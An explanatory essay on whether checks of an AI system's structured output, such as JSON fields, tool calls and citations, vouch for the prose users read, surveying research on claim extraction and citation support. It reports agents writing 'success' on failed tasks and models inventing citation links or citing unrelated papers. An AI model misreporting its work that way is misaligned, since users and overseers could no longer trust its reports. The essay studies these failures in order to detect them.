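# Does checking an AI system's structured output vouch for the text its users read?

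## The two outputs and the kinds of check

Many AI systems built on language models now give answers with two parts. One is text for a person. The other is machine-readable, such as a link to a source, a form with named fields or a command to another piece of software. Developers routinely use programs to test the machine-readable part, which can be done quickly and in bulk. Testing the text is slower and less certain, because someone has to work out what the sentences mean. It is therefore tempting to accept a passed test of the machine-readable part in place of a test of the text.

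*Prose* is the free text that the user reads in an answer or report. *Structured output* is the machine-readable part that comes with it. It can be a citation, a field in JSON (a common format for labelled data), a tool call (a command the model writes for other software to run), a status code, or a formal statement for a proof checker (a program that verifies mathematical arguments). A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects the structured output.

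### One answer from an invented travel assistant

Suppose an airline has cancelled a flight to Lisbon and a passenger asks the airline's assistant what happens now. The airline, the passenger and the answer are all invented. The passenger reads this:

> The airline cancelled your flight to Lisbon on 3 March. I have refunded your fare of $412 [1]. The airline will give you a hotel room tonight [2]. Your flight home on 10 March still stands. Moving to a later flight costs nothing. Your travel insurance will pay for your meals.

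With the paragraph come two citations, a JSON record and a call to the airline's refund tool:

```
citation 1: page "Refunds"
  passage: "Passengers may request a refund when we cancel a flight."
citation 2: page "Overnight delays"
  passage: "We may offer a hotel room, subject to availability."
```

record: {
  "booking": "K7PQ2M",
  "outbound_date": "2027-03-03",  "outbound_status": "cancelled",
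  "return_date": "2027-03-10",    "return_status": "cancelled",
  "fare_paid_usd": 214,
  "refund_status": "requested",
  "change_fee_usd": 0
}

call: request_refund(booking="K7PQ2M", amount_usd=214)
```

There are five questions one might want a check to settle about an answer like this.

1. Parsing: does the structured output have the required form?
2. Existence: do the things it points to exist?
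3. Truth: are the statements in it true?
4. Agreement: do the claims in the prose match their counterparts in the structured output?
5. Coverage: does every claim in the prose have a counterpart?

The answer passes the parsing test because the JSON is well formed and every field has the right type. It passes the existence test because both pages are on the airline's website, the booking is in its system and the refund tool is real. It passes the truth test because the quoted passages appear on those pages, the airline cancelled both flights, the passenger paid $214, and a refund request is waiting in a queue. None of the three tests takes the paragraph as an input, so a dashboard built on them would show no fault, even though the passenger expects $412 that nobody has paid and will turn up at the airport on 10 March for a flight that does not exist.

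Agreement and coverage compare the prose with the structured output by counting claims. A *claim* is one statement in the prose that could be true or false. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on correcting long answers from language models, uses nearly the same unit, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The Lisbon paragraph has seven claims, because the refund sentence holds two (that the refund has happened, and that the fare was $412). *Coverage* is the share of claims in the prose that have a counterpart in the structured output. Only the insurance claim has none, so coverage is 6/7, or 86%. *Agreement* is the share of covered claims that match their counterpart in meaning. Only the cancellation and the free change match, so agreement is 2/6, or 33%. Splitting the sentences differently would change these figures somewhat, so the splitting needs its own rules.

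### Why valid JSON is a guarantee of form only

Structured output can now be made to pass a parsing check almost automatically. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields an object must have and the type of each, and the software around the model forces the output to fit. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method, called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI's system first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. After each token, the system works out which tokens could legally come next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and has the model draw from the rest. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the model's output matched the schema 93% of the time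 with training alone and 100% of the time with the constraint added.

After the model writes the field name `fare_paid_usd` and the colon, the grammar rules out letters but allows any digits. It accepts both 214 and 412, because it contains nothing about the booking that could rule out the wrong fare. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that the values inside the object can still be wrong.

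Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for its Claude models, lists three exceptions even to the guarantee of form: a refusal, an answer that hits its length limit, and fixed values whose capitalization may differ from the schema's. It also includes an example similar to the Lisbon case. A user wants help with a trip to Paris, and the model can call a flight-search tool with parameters that are guaranteed to be valid. The model must return an object with a `summary` field. The schema requires only that the summary be a string, which can be any run of characters, so the object would still be valid if that field contained the whole Lisbon paragraph.

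A schema can also lead to an error, since a required field has to hold something. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current developer guide, warns that a model may make up values to comply with the schema when the input is unrelated to it. The guide suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, for example empty parameters.

A well-formed object can still contain the wrong amount, query, citation or decision, as Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*. They scored form and correctness separately on five business tasks and found that many objects passed the schema but fell short on the task, especially when the job was to extract fields from documents or answer questions about a policy.

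In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between fitting the schema and getting the values right for 21 models. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema about 99% of the time and got about 80% of the values exactly right. In one of their examples, the source text supports "country music artist" but a model returns "American country music artist", which every validator accepts. Their scoring is strict, though. It counts "United States" as an error where the answer key has "American", and does the same for a correct list in the wrong order, so some of the missing 20% would not mislead anyone. The researchers also work for a company whose own model ranked sixth.

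*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case in which enforcing a schema made a model's output less accurate. Ray gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device, 200 requests to schedule a meeting. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in the other the software enforced the schema. A program that compared the objects with the requests accepted 91.5% of them in the first condition and 48.0% in the second. Every object in both conditions was valid, so a check of validity alone would have missed the drop. One request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the object had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. Of the 104 failures under the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong, which looks more like a quirk of one model with one field than a general rate. Another small model in Ray's tests got more answers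 right under a schema.

### How the prose and the structured output come apart

Truth in the structured output does the reader no good if the prose departs from it. That has already cost an airline money. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply were a link to a page on the airline's website, and according to the page the policy did not cover requests after travel. The link worked and the page gave the airline's actual policy, so a check on existence and truth would have passed. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that the correct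 information was available elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. (Air Canada never explained what kind of system the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model.)

Moffatt's case involved a direct contradiction. The two outputs can also differ in at least four other ways, and the Lisbon answer has an example of each.

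| In the prose | In the structured output | Way of coming apart |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance will pay for meals | Nothing | Claim with no counterpart |
| The fare was $412 | `fare_paid_usd`: 214 | Changed value |
| The airline will give you a hotel room | "We may offer a hotel room, subject to availability" | Stronger wording |
| The flight home still stands | `return_status`: cancelled | Flat contradiction |
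| The airline cancelled your flight; moving to a later one costs nothing | Both correct, but under this airline's rules a refund request closes the booking | Misleading whole made of true parts |

A claim with no counterpart differs from a contradiction because it may well be true. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by labelling claims against a database as entailed, contradicted, or not enough information. Its database of California schools can settle which cities have the lowest enrolment. It has nothing on homeschooling, so no check on the data, however strict, bears on the claim that most families in the small town of Hyampom teach their children at home. Of the 30 models tested, more than half labelled fewer than 55% of the claims correctly, and many struggled to recognise that the evidence was missing.

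A conflict between prose and structured output does not by itself show which is wrong. The Lisbon record is right and the paragraph wrong, but Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, found the reverse. They had small models solve mathematics problems and return an object with a `reasoning` field and an `answer` field. Occasionally the reasoning reached the correct number but the answer field held a different one. They counted these cases with an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. The cases made up 1.5–1.8% of the small remainder of valid but wrong answers left after prompt tuning. Though rare, these conflicts occurred within single objects a few lines long.

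The most common worry with citations is that the text is worded more strongly than its source. A source *supports* a claim when it gives adequate grounds for it, and *FactCorrector* requires at least one passage that supports the claim beyond debate. The second Lisbon citation exists and its quotation is accurate, but it fails to support its sentence because "We may offer a hotel room" does not give adequate grounds for "will give you a hotel room".

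Support is in turn separate from *citation faithfulness*, which is whether the cited source actually influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage seems to fit. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among its sources. Support is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but faithfulness matters to one who wants to know where the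 claim came from.

A text that misleads as a whole is the hardest kind to catch, because each of its claims can match a counterpart in the structured output. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from such cases. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a model write a fluent text in the new order without inventing anything. In their example, a man's violence originally comes before a breakup and before the woman's outing with someone else. After the shuffle, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. A well-known checker that verifies facts one at a time had an AUC-ROC score of 50.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of honest texts from misleading ones. Models that read the whole text did somewhat better, with a best score of 64.2.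 Those were mostly small models from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. A stronger model would not fix fact-by-fact checking, because splitting the text into facts discards the order of events before any verification starts.

### Who wrote the record

A check on truth needs something to compare the structured output with, and the source of that comparison matters a great deal. A *self-written record* is a structured entry that the model writes, such as a status field with the value "success". An *independent record* is an entry that the surrounding system makes, such as a tool's return value or the state of a database. The JSON record in the Lisbon answer is self-written. So is the refund call, which shows the model's request but not what happened next. If the refund tool returns "queued for review", that return value is an independent record.

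Suppose the model had written `"refund_status": "paid"`. The field would parse and agree with the sentence "I have refunded your fare", but both would be wrong. The model writes the sentence and the field from the same context, so a single mistake can easily end up in both, and their agreement then doesn't show that either is correct.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it *false success* when an agent says a task is done but the independent record shows it is not. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools.) In the paper's opening example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Part of the study uses AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where agents write their own status field at the end and separate tests check the resulting state of the apps. Two of the four agent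 designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had completed the task. In the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs ended with a status, and 1,425 of those statuses (75.8%) were "success".

One can work out how little such an entry is worth. An entry of "success" should raise the odds that the task is done by the ratio

P("success" written | task done) / P("success" written | task not done).

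For an agent that always writes "success", the ratio is 1 and the entry carries no information. For the two better designs, the denominator is 0.758 among runs that wrote a status, and the numerator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most about 1.32. Someone who gave the task a 50% chance of being done would raise that estimate to at most 57% after reading "success". The models in those runs, including GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may well report failures more reliably, but the denominator still has to be measured for each agent.

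Independent records can also be wrong, when a tool has a bug or a database is out of date. But these errors have different causes from the model's, so they are much less likely to match the text the model wrote for the user.

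## Splitting the prose into claims and matching them to the structured output

Coverage and agreement can only be measured against a list of the claims in the prose. For a single answer like the Lisbon one, a reader can make that list by eye. Thousands of answers a day call for a procedure, and the usual one has five steps:

1. Choose the sentences with checkable content.
2. Split them into claims.
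3. Give each claim the context it needs to make sense alone.
4. Find its counterpart in the structured output.
5. Judge whether the counterpart entails the claim.

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The library had 4,180 visits" entails "The library had more than 4,000 visits", but the second does not entail the first. Researchers call the first three steps *claim extraction*. Most research on it comes from fact-checking, which checks claims against search results or an encyclopedia instead of a JSON record.

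### One paragraph worked to a finished table

Suppose an assistant writes a monthly summary for the manager of an invented library branch:

> Here is the February summary for the Elm Street branch. It was a good month. The branch began opening late on weekdays, and it had 4,180 visits, 10% more than in January. Members can borrow a laptop for two weeks if they book ahead. Staff have recovered both missing laptops. A second printer and a new scanner arrive in March. The late opening has clearly paid off.

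The assistant also fills in a record, and every value in it is correct:

```
{
  "branch": "Elm Street",             "month": "2027-02",
  "late_opening_from": "2027-02-22",  "late_opening_days": "Mon-Fri",
  "visits": 4180,                     "visits_previous_month": 3800,
  "visits_by_week": [1150, 1130, 980, 920],
  "laptop_loan_days": 14,             "laptop_booking_required": true,
  "missing_laptops": 2,               "missing_laptops_located": 2
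}
```

Step 1 removes the first two sentences of the summary. One only announces the summary, and the other contains "a good month", a judgement that no figure could settle. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a language model for this step in its extractor, Claimify. The model reads each sentence with its neighbours, then keeps it, discards it, or rewrites it to leave only the checkable part. The last sentence of the summary is harder to classify. "Clearly paid off" sounds like opinion, but a manager will take it to mean that late opening brought in visitors. The figures are relevant to that claim, so the sentence stays.

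At step 2, the sentence about visits splits into three claims, and the one about the printer and scanner into two. Splitting has no natural end, as Metropolitansky and Larson show with the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which obviously contains two claims but could be split further until "California exists" is a separate claim. Coverage for this paragraph is 86% if the printer and scanner count as one claim, and 75% if they count as two. It is best to settle on a rule before counting, such as one claim for each thing that could be wrong separately.

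Step 3 restores the context each claim lost in the split. "It had 4,180 visits" needs a branch and a month, and both are in the opening sentence, so the extractor must still be able to see sentences that step 1 discarded. The amount of context added also matters. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a page about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it, but if it adds her birth date and club, hardly any page would confirm the whole claim, even if the medal were real. They recommend choosing, from the wordings that identify the person, the one that the most documents could support.

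Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim includes enough context by writing a second version with as much context as possible, looking for evidence for both versions, and checking whether the verdicts differ. In one example, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct. About 80% of the claims from four extractors passed this test. When a sentence has two readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify extracts no claims from it.

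Steps 4 and 5 produce the table.

| Claim with its context | Counterpart | Does the counterpart entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Elm Street branch began opening late on weekdays in February 2027 | `late_opening_from`, `late_opening_days` | Yes |
| The branch had 4,180 visits in February 2027 | `visits`: 4180 | Yes |
| The branch had 10% more visits in February than in January 2027 | `visits`: 4180, `visits_previous_month`: 3800 | Yes (4180/3800 = 1.10) |
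| Members of the branch who book ahead can borrow a laptop for two weeks | `laptop_loan_days`: 14, `laptop_booking_required`: true | Yes |
| Staff have recovered both of the branch's missing laptops | `missing_laptops_located`: 2 | No, they have only located them |
| A second printer arrives at the branch in March 2027 | None | |
| A new scanner arrives at the branch in March 2027 | None | |
| Late opening brought more visitors to the branch | `late_opening_from`, `visits_by_week` | No, visits fell in the only week with late opening |

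Six of the eight claims have a counterpart in the structured output, so coverage is 75%. Four of those six follow from their counterparts, so agreement is 67%. Some of the "yes" entries depend on the fields meaning what their names suggest. For example, `visits` might count people through the door or members who signed in, and the prose doesn't make clear which. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about fact-checking in general, that filling in names and pronouns still leaves open which period, population or measure a figure refers to.

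### Why the test runs from the record to the prose

The laptop claim shows why the direction of step 5 matters. If staff have recovered the laptops, they must have located them, so the sentence entails the record. A test of whether the sentence entails the record would therefore pass the claim, even though the sentence could be wrong when the record is right. For example, someone may have traced both laptops to a pawnshop that refuses to give them back.

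If a check shows that a record is true, any claim the record entails is also true. A claim that entails the record but isn't entailed by it can still be false. Exaggerations are usually like this, because a stronger statement tends to entail the weaker one it came from. Testing whether the claim entails the record would therefore pass the Lisbon answer's promise of a hotel room.

Papers on claim extraction also report an entailment test, but a different one. Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the original sentence entails the extracted claim. That catches anything the extractor has invented. It does not catch what the extractor has left out, because "Staff have recovered a laptop" also follows from the original sentence. Three conditions have to hold before a verdict on the claims carries over to the sentence:

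- The sentence entails each claim, so the extractor has invented nothing.
- The claims taken together entail the sentence, so the extractor has lost nothing.
- The record entails each claim.

The second and third conditions are enough to show that the record entails the sentence. The first prevents false alarms, since a claim invented during splitting can fail the check even when the sentence is correct. The second is the hardest to establish. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth conditions. Researchers instead measure how much of the text their extractors capture.

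### How much of the text the extractors capture

*Extraction coverage*, which the papers on extraction simply call coverage, is the share of a text's checkable content that ends up on the list of claims. Coverage of the structured output uses that list as its denominator, so it cannot show what the extractor missed. If an extractor discards the last sentence of the library summary as opinion, agreement rises from 67% to 80% because the most misleading claim in the paragraph is no longer counted.

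Metropolitansky and Larson measured how much of the information in each sentence the extracted claims covered. One extractor might turn "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into a claim about "numerous stars and stripes", while another might give both numbers. Counting covered sentences would score the two equally, so they had a model break each sentence into pieces of information, label each piece as checkable or not, and decide whether the claims captured it. The texts were 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, and every extractor ran on GPT-4o.

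| Extractor | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable pieces captured | Captured pieces that were checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% |

Almost everything VeriScore extracted was faithful to the text, but it missed 44% of the checkable content. DnD missed the least, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the source. No extractor was best on every measure, and even Claimify missed about an eighth of the content. GPT-4o also graded the results, though the researchers reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of its decisions about what the claims captured. They excluded the 19% of sentences where the model and human annotators disagreed on whether there was anything to check, which probably raised the scores of all four extractors.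 GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figures are a better guide to the trade-off between faithfulness and coverage than to current performance.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, use a coarser measure called extraction coverage, the share of source sentences that receive a verdict. They multiply it by balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. Using GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck scored 52.4 and VeriScore 47.4. Their balanced accuracy was almost equal (64.8% and 64.5%), so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the gap. Nearly all of it came from extraction coverage, which was 80.9% for ElementCheck and 73.5% for VeriScore.

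Extraction coverage also depends heavily on the model. ElementCheck's coverage ranged from 78.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 93.6% with Qwen3-235B, and coverage for another system, FastFact, ranged from 44.1% to 86.3%. A figure published for one model is therefore weak evidence of the same extractor's coverage with another. The measure can also overstate coverage, because it counts a whole sentence as covered once the sentence has a verdict, even if one clause went unchecked.

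The roughest measure of an extractor is the share of answers from which it extracts no claims. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 300 medical answers that a model had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit, assuming that every such answer contains something checkable. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of them. MedScore's own extractor found claims in all 300 and averaged 13.6 per answer, compared with 3.9 for VeriScore. On looser, human-written answers from Yahoo, VeriScore found no claims in 54% and MedScore found none in 10%. VeriScore returned "No Verifiable Claim" for one Yahoo answer that mentioned starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight and added that quick weight loss is never healthy.

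More claims are not always better, however. FActScore, an early and widely used pipeline, averaged 28.6 claims per answer on the same medical answers. When two annotators checked three answers by hand, they accepted only 14 of its 75 claims, against 28 of 39 for MedScore. Three answers is a tiny sample, but the choice of claim list also had a large effect on the final score across the whole set. GPT-4o judged 32% of FActScore's claims true, compared with 70% of MedScore's and 82% of VeriScore's. The answers were the same each time, so such a percentage means little without a description of how the claims were extracted.

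*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports how faithful its extracted claims are but does not measure how much of the text's content they capture. Its system extracted 10,032 claims from 200 long answers, while an older system, RefChecker, extracted 5,198 from the same answers. RefChecker may have missed half the content or may just have split it into larger claims, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

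### What extractors drop and what they add

An extractor can easily drop qualifiers when it splits a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", which an extractor might reduce to "Miller has been described as an architect". That claim follows from the sentence, but a page about a different man, a building architect called John Miller, would lead a checker to mark it "supported".

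TriQua attaches qualifiers to a core statement. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core is the population figure, and the date and the exclusion are separate qualifiers. The verifier sees the whole claim but can mark one part as wrong, so a wrong year counts as one error out of three parts. On the 200 long answers, 98.5% of TriQua's claims followed from the source, compared with 92.9% for RefChecker, which splits everything into subject, relation and object. Partial credit suits an average over many answers better than a single table, because a claim with the wrong year doesn't help a reader who needs the 2026 figure, even if the rest is right.

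Losing a condition causes the opposite problem, because the claim becomes stronger than the sentence it came from. One doctor's answer in the MedScore data said that if certain tests were rare or uncommon, the patient might be referred to a specialist who knew them better. FActScore turned this into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The answer never asserted the first two, and the third has lost its condition. Testing whether the sentence entails each claim should catch all three, but it would miss the claim about Miller.

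Extractors also sometimes invent details when they add context to a claim, as Liu and colleagues found by inspecting VeriScore's output. Even accurate additions can make a supported claim fail. Gunjal and Durrett took claims from ChatGPT answers, added context, and generated evidence that supported the original claim but not the addition. One claim was that an album came out in 2018, and the added context was that it was a compilation. If the evidence gives the date but doesn't mention a compilation, the whole claim fails. They estimate that about 6% of claims are open to this kind of error.

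The openings and endings of answers are especially at risk in step 1. ElementCheck's filter removes subjective comments, instructions and "navigational discourse", the sentences that guide a reader through a text. Much of this can be removed without harm, but a conclusion often gives the answer's judgement, as in "The late opening has clearly paid off", and it may be the only sentence a busy manager remembers. Instructions also matter in medical answers. MedScore rewrites "Take ibuprofen for your pain" as a statement so that it can be checked, whereas ElementCheck would discard it. Introductions can also determine what later lines mean. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice or a report of what a company does, depending on a lead-in that their extractor may not see.

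Splitting can go wrong in many ways, and it may not improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared it with giving a model the whole claim and the evidence together. On a collection of short but difficult claims, checking claims whole scored 86.2 on a 100-point scale called F1, while the splitting methods TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker scored 85.9, 83.6 and 81.1. ElementCheck verifies simple sentences whole and splits only those with long or disconnected chains of facts. For a short answer with a small record beside it, testing whole sentences is probably safer, but the resulting table is coarser because a sentence with one wrong figure among three fails as a unit.

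### True claims that mislead together

Even perfect extraction misses false conclusions that readers draw from supported claims. Without its last sentence, the library summary would still say this about visits: "The branch began opening late on weekdays, and it had 4,180 visits, 10% more than in January." The record entails all three claims, but most readers would conclude that late opening brought people in. In fact, late opening began on 22 February, after the three busiest weeks of the month.

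The benchmark of shuffled stories that Zheng and colleagues built, called MontageLie, tests for this systematically. They measured how far each shuffle departed from the true order by counting inversions, which are pairs of events that have swapped places:

shuffle degree = number of swapped pairs / number of possible pairs

A story with five events has ten possible pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them and gives a degree of 0.1. The easiest false stories have a degree of 0.80 to 0.90, close to a full reversal, and the hardest have a degree of 0.05 to 0.15. When the researchers gave a model the whole shuffled list, it often failed to keep the new order, so they supplied the events one at a time and told it that each came after the last. They made four false versions of each of 1,303 summaries. They also paraphrased every text with devices such as flashbacks, so that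 a checker could not rely on comparing the order of the sentences. Annotators who checked 200 of the false stories found that almost all kept the original events intact and changed the meaning.

GPT-4o-mini, the best of the existing evaluators, scored 68.8 on the easiest stories and 58.6 on the hardest, with chance at 50. Small rearrangements are the realistic ones, since a model that gets a chronology wrong is more likely to misplace one event than to tell the story backwards.

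Zheng and colleagues responded with a checker of their own, DoveScore, that verifies order as well as facts. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

score = α × (share of events correct) × (1 − shuffle degree) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here α is the proportion of the facts that are events. DoveScore averaged 65.3, far above fact-by-fact checking with the same model, but only about one point above what that model scored when simply given the whole text. On the hardest stories DoveScore fell to 57.9, and the formula suggests why. In a five-event story with one swap and every fact correct, the penalty is at most 10%, however badly the swap misrepresents who provoked whom. Extraction errors can easily hide a difference that small.

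Another approach is to keep the links between events when splitting the text. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to identify relations such as cause, time, attribution and negation before it writes claims. Their full method averaged 71.8 across six fact-checking tests, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt on the same base model. The training changed several things at once, so the gain may not come from this step. The tests used biographies and ordinary questions rather than rearranged stories. The model processes one sentence at a time, with two sentences of context on either side, so it would probably miss a causal link between distant paragraphs.

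The library sentence raises another difficulty because its only link is the word "and". Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this is a limit of entailment itself, since readers routinely infer more than a sentence strictly implies. When readers are told that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her, they assume that the fight came first and often that it was the reason. If the decision came first, the sentence misleads them even though it is true.

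A single claim can mislead in the same way. Suppose a database contains the fact that tariffs for France will go up 10%. This entails "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because in logic "A or B" is true whenever A is. A reader would infer that other countries may face the increase, which the database doesn't support. Step 5 passes this sentence even when it checks entailment in the right direction. Linguists call such unstated meanings *implicatures*. Kekatos and colleagues, who otherwise favour formal methods, accept the argument as showing a real limit of splitting a text, which may preserve its truth but not what it implies.

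Chan and colleagues propose *claim expansion* as a remedy. A language model lists the conclusions that a reader would probably draw from a claim, a formal checker tests each one, and the claim loses credit for those that fail. For the library summary, this would add rows such as "Late opening began before most of February's visits", which is false according to the record. They also considered showing users the logical derivation and letting them decide, but doubted that many users would read it or spot the problem if they did.

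The proposal comes without an experiment, and it has a weakness that its proposers raise against a rival idea. People who read "It is possible that interest rates will rise" fairly infer that rates may also not rise. That inference is not valid in formal logic, so claim expansion would mark down an honest sentence. Using a language model for the second test as well might avoid this, but it would lose the certainty that made formal checking attractive.

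*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public debate, found that models could often work out how readers were likely to interpret a message from the claim and a little context. They were much less reliable at identifying how a message misled, especially when it did so by omission. Models may therefore be more useful for listing a reader's inferences than for explaining what is wrong with them.

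Omissions are hard to detect because no claim in the text corresponds to the missing fact. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, reconstructs the missing fact in words from other sources on the same event. Structured output makes the search easier because the record may already contain what the prose left out. A checker can start from the table and look for fields that no claim uses. Without its last sentence, the library summary would not use `visits_by_week`, whose four numbers are enough to show the manager that the rise came before the late opening.

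## Citations that exist, citations that support the sentence, and citations the answer relied on

The library record contained its own facts, so checking a claim against it meant reading a field. A citation contains only the address of a page, and the facts are on that page. A program can usually confirm in seconds that the page exists, but comparing the page with the claim takes a reader or an LLM judge. Finding out whether the model used the page when it wrote the answer usually means running the model again on altered sources.

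### Whether the page exists

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. When a link returned an error, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale, meaning a real page had gone offline, if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all links were invented.

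Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, invented 10.7% of their links, while models that search once and then answer invented 4.8%. But the comparison included only two agents. Google's cited 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap is therefore better evidence about Google's agent than about agents in general.

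Separating stale links from invented ones helps a developer decide what to fix. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's agent were stale, which suggests that it had retrieved those pages from an out-of-date index. A fresher index would help the agent, but it wouldn't help four of OpenAI's simpler search models, whose failed links were all invented.

The researchers describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never copied would count as invented. The systems are also mostly from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence from ordinary use gives lower rates. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes chat histories that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. A similar test classed between 0.3% and 1.9% of the cited addresses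 as invented, depending on the platform.

Dead links are also fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their own answers. Failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were live. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

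### Whether the page supports the claim

A working link can lead to the wrong page. A model answering a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and cited article 34407296 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. That article exists, but it is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Only the citation was wrong, since the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial.

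*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) has models answer unsolved biomedical questions using search tools. These questions have no answer key, so a model has to find its own evidence, whereas on a solved question it may get credit for reproducing the source the key expects. Jeong collected 4,863 citations from three open-weight models and found that only about 0.7% had made-up identifiers. The first count overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it treated temporary refusals by busy databases as missing records.

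An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract behind each working citation and decided whether they supported the claim, partly supported it, or did not support it. Jeong calls a citation that does not support its claim a "wrong-paper" citation. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a different developer, judged the citations again.

| Model | Identifiers that exist | Working citations judged | Support | Partly support | Wrong paper | Wrong paper according to Opus 4.7 |
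|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

An existence check would have passed more than 99% of these citations, of which well under half fully supported their claims according to GLM-5.1. DeepSeek-V4 dominates the totals because it cited so much. If each model counted equally, the wrong-paper rate would be about 30%, but that figure leans heavily on 97 citations from GLM-5.1. (GLM-5.1 was both a judge and a contestant, and it gave itself the worst marks, so favouritism does not seem to be a problem.)

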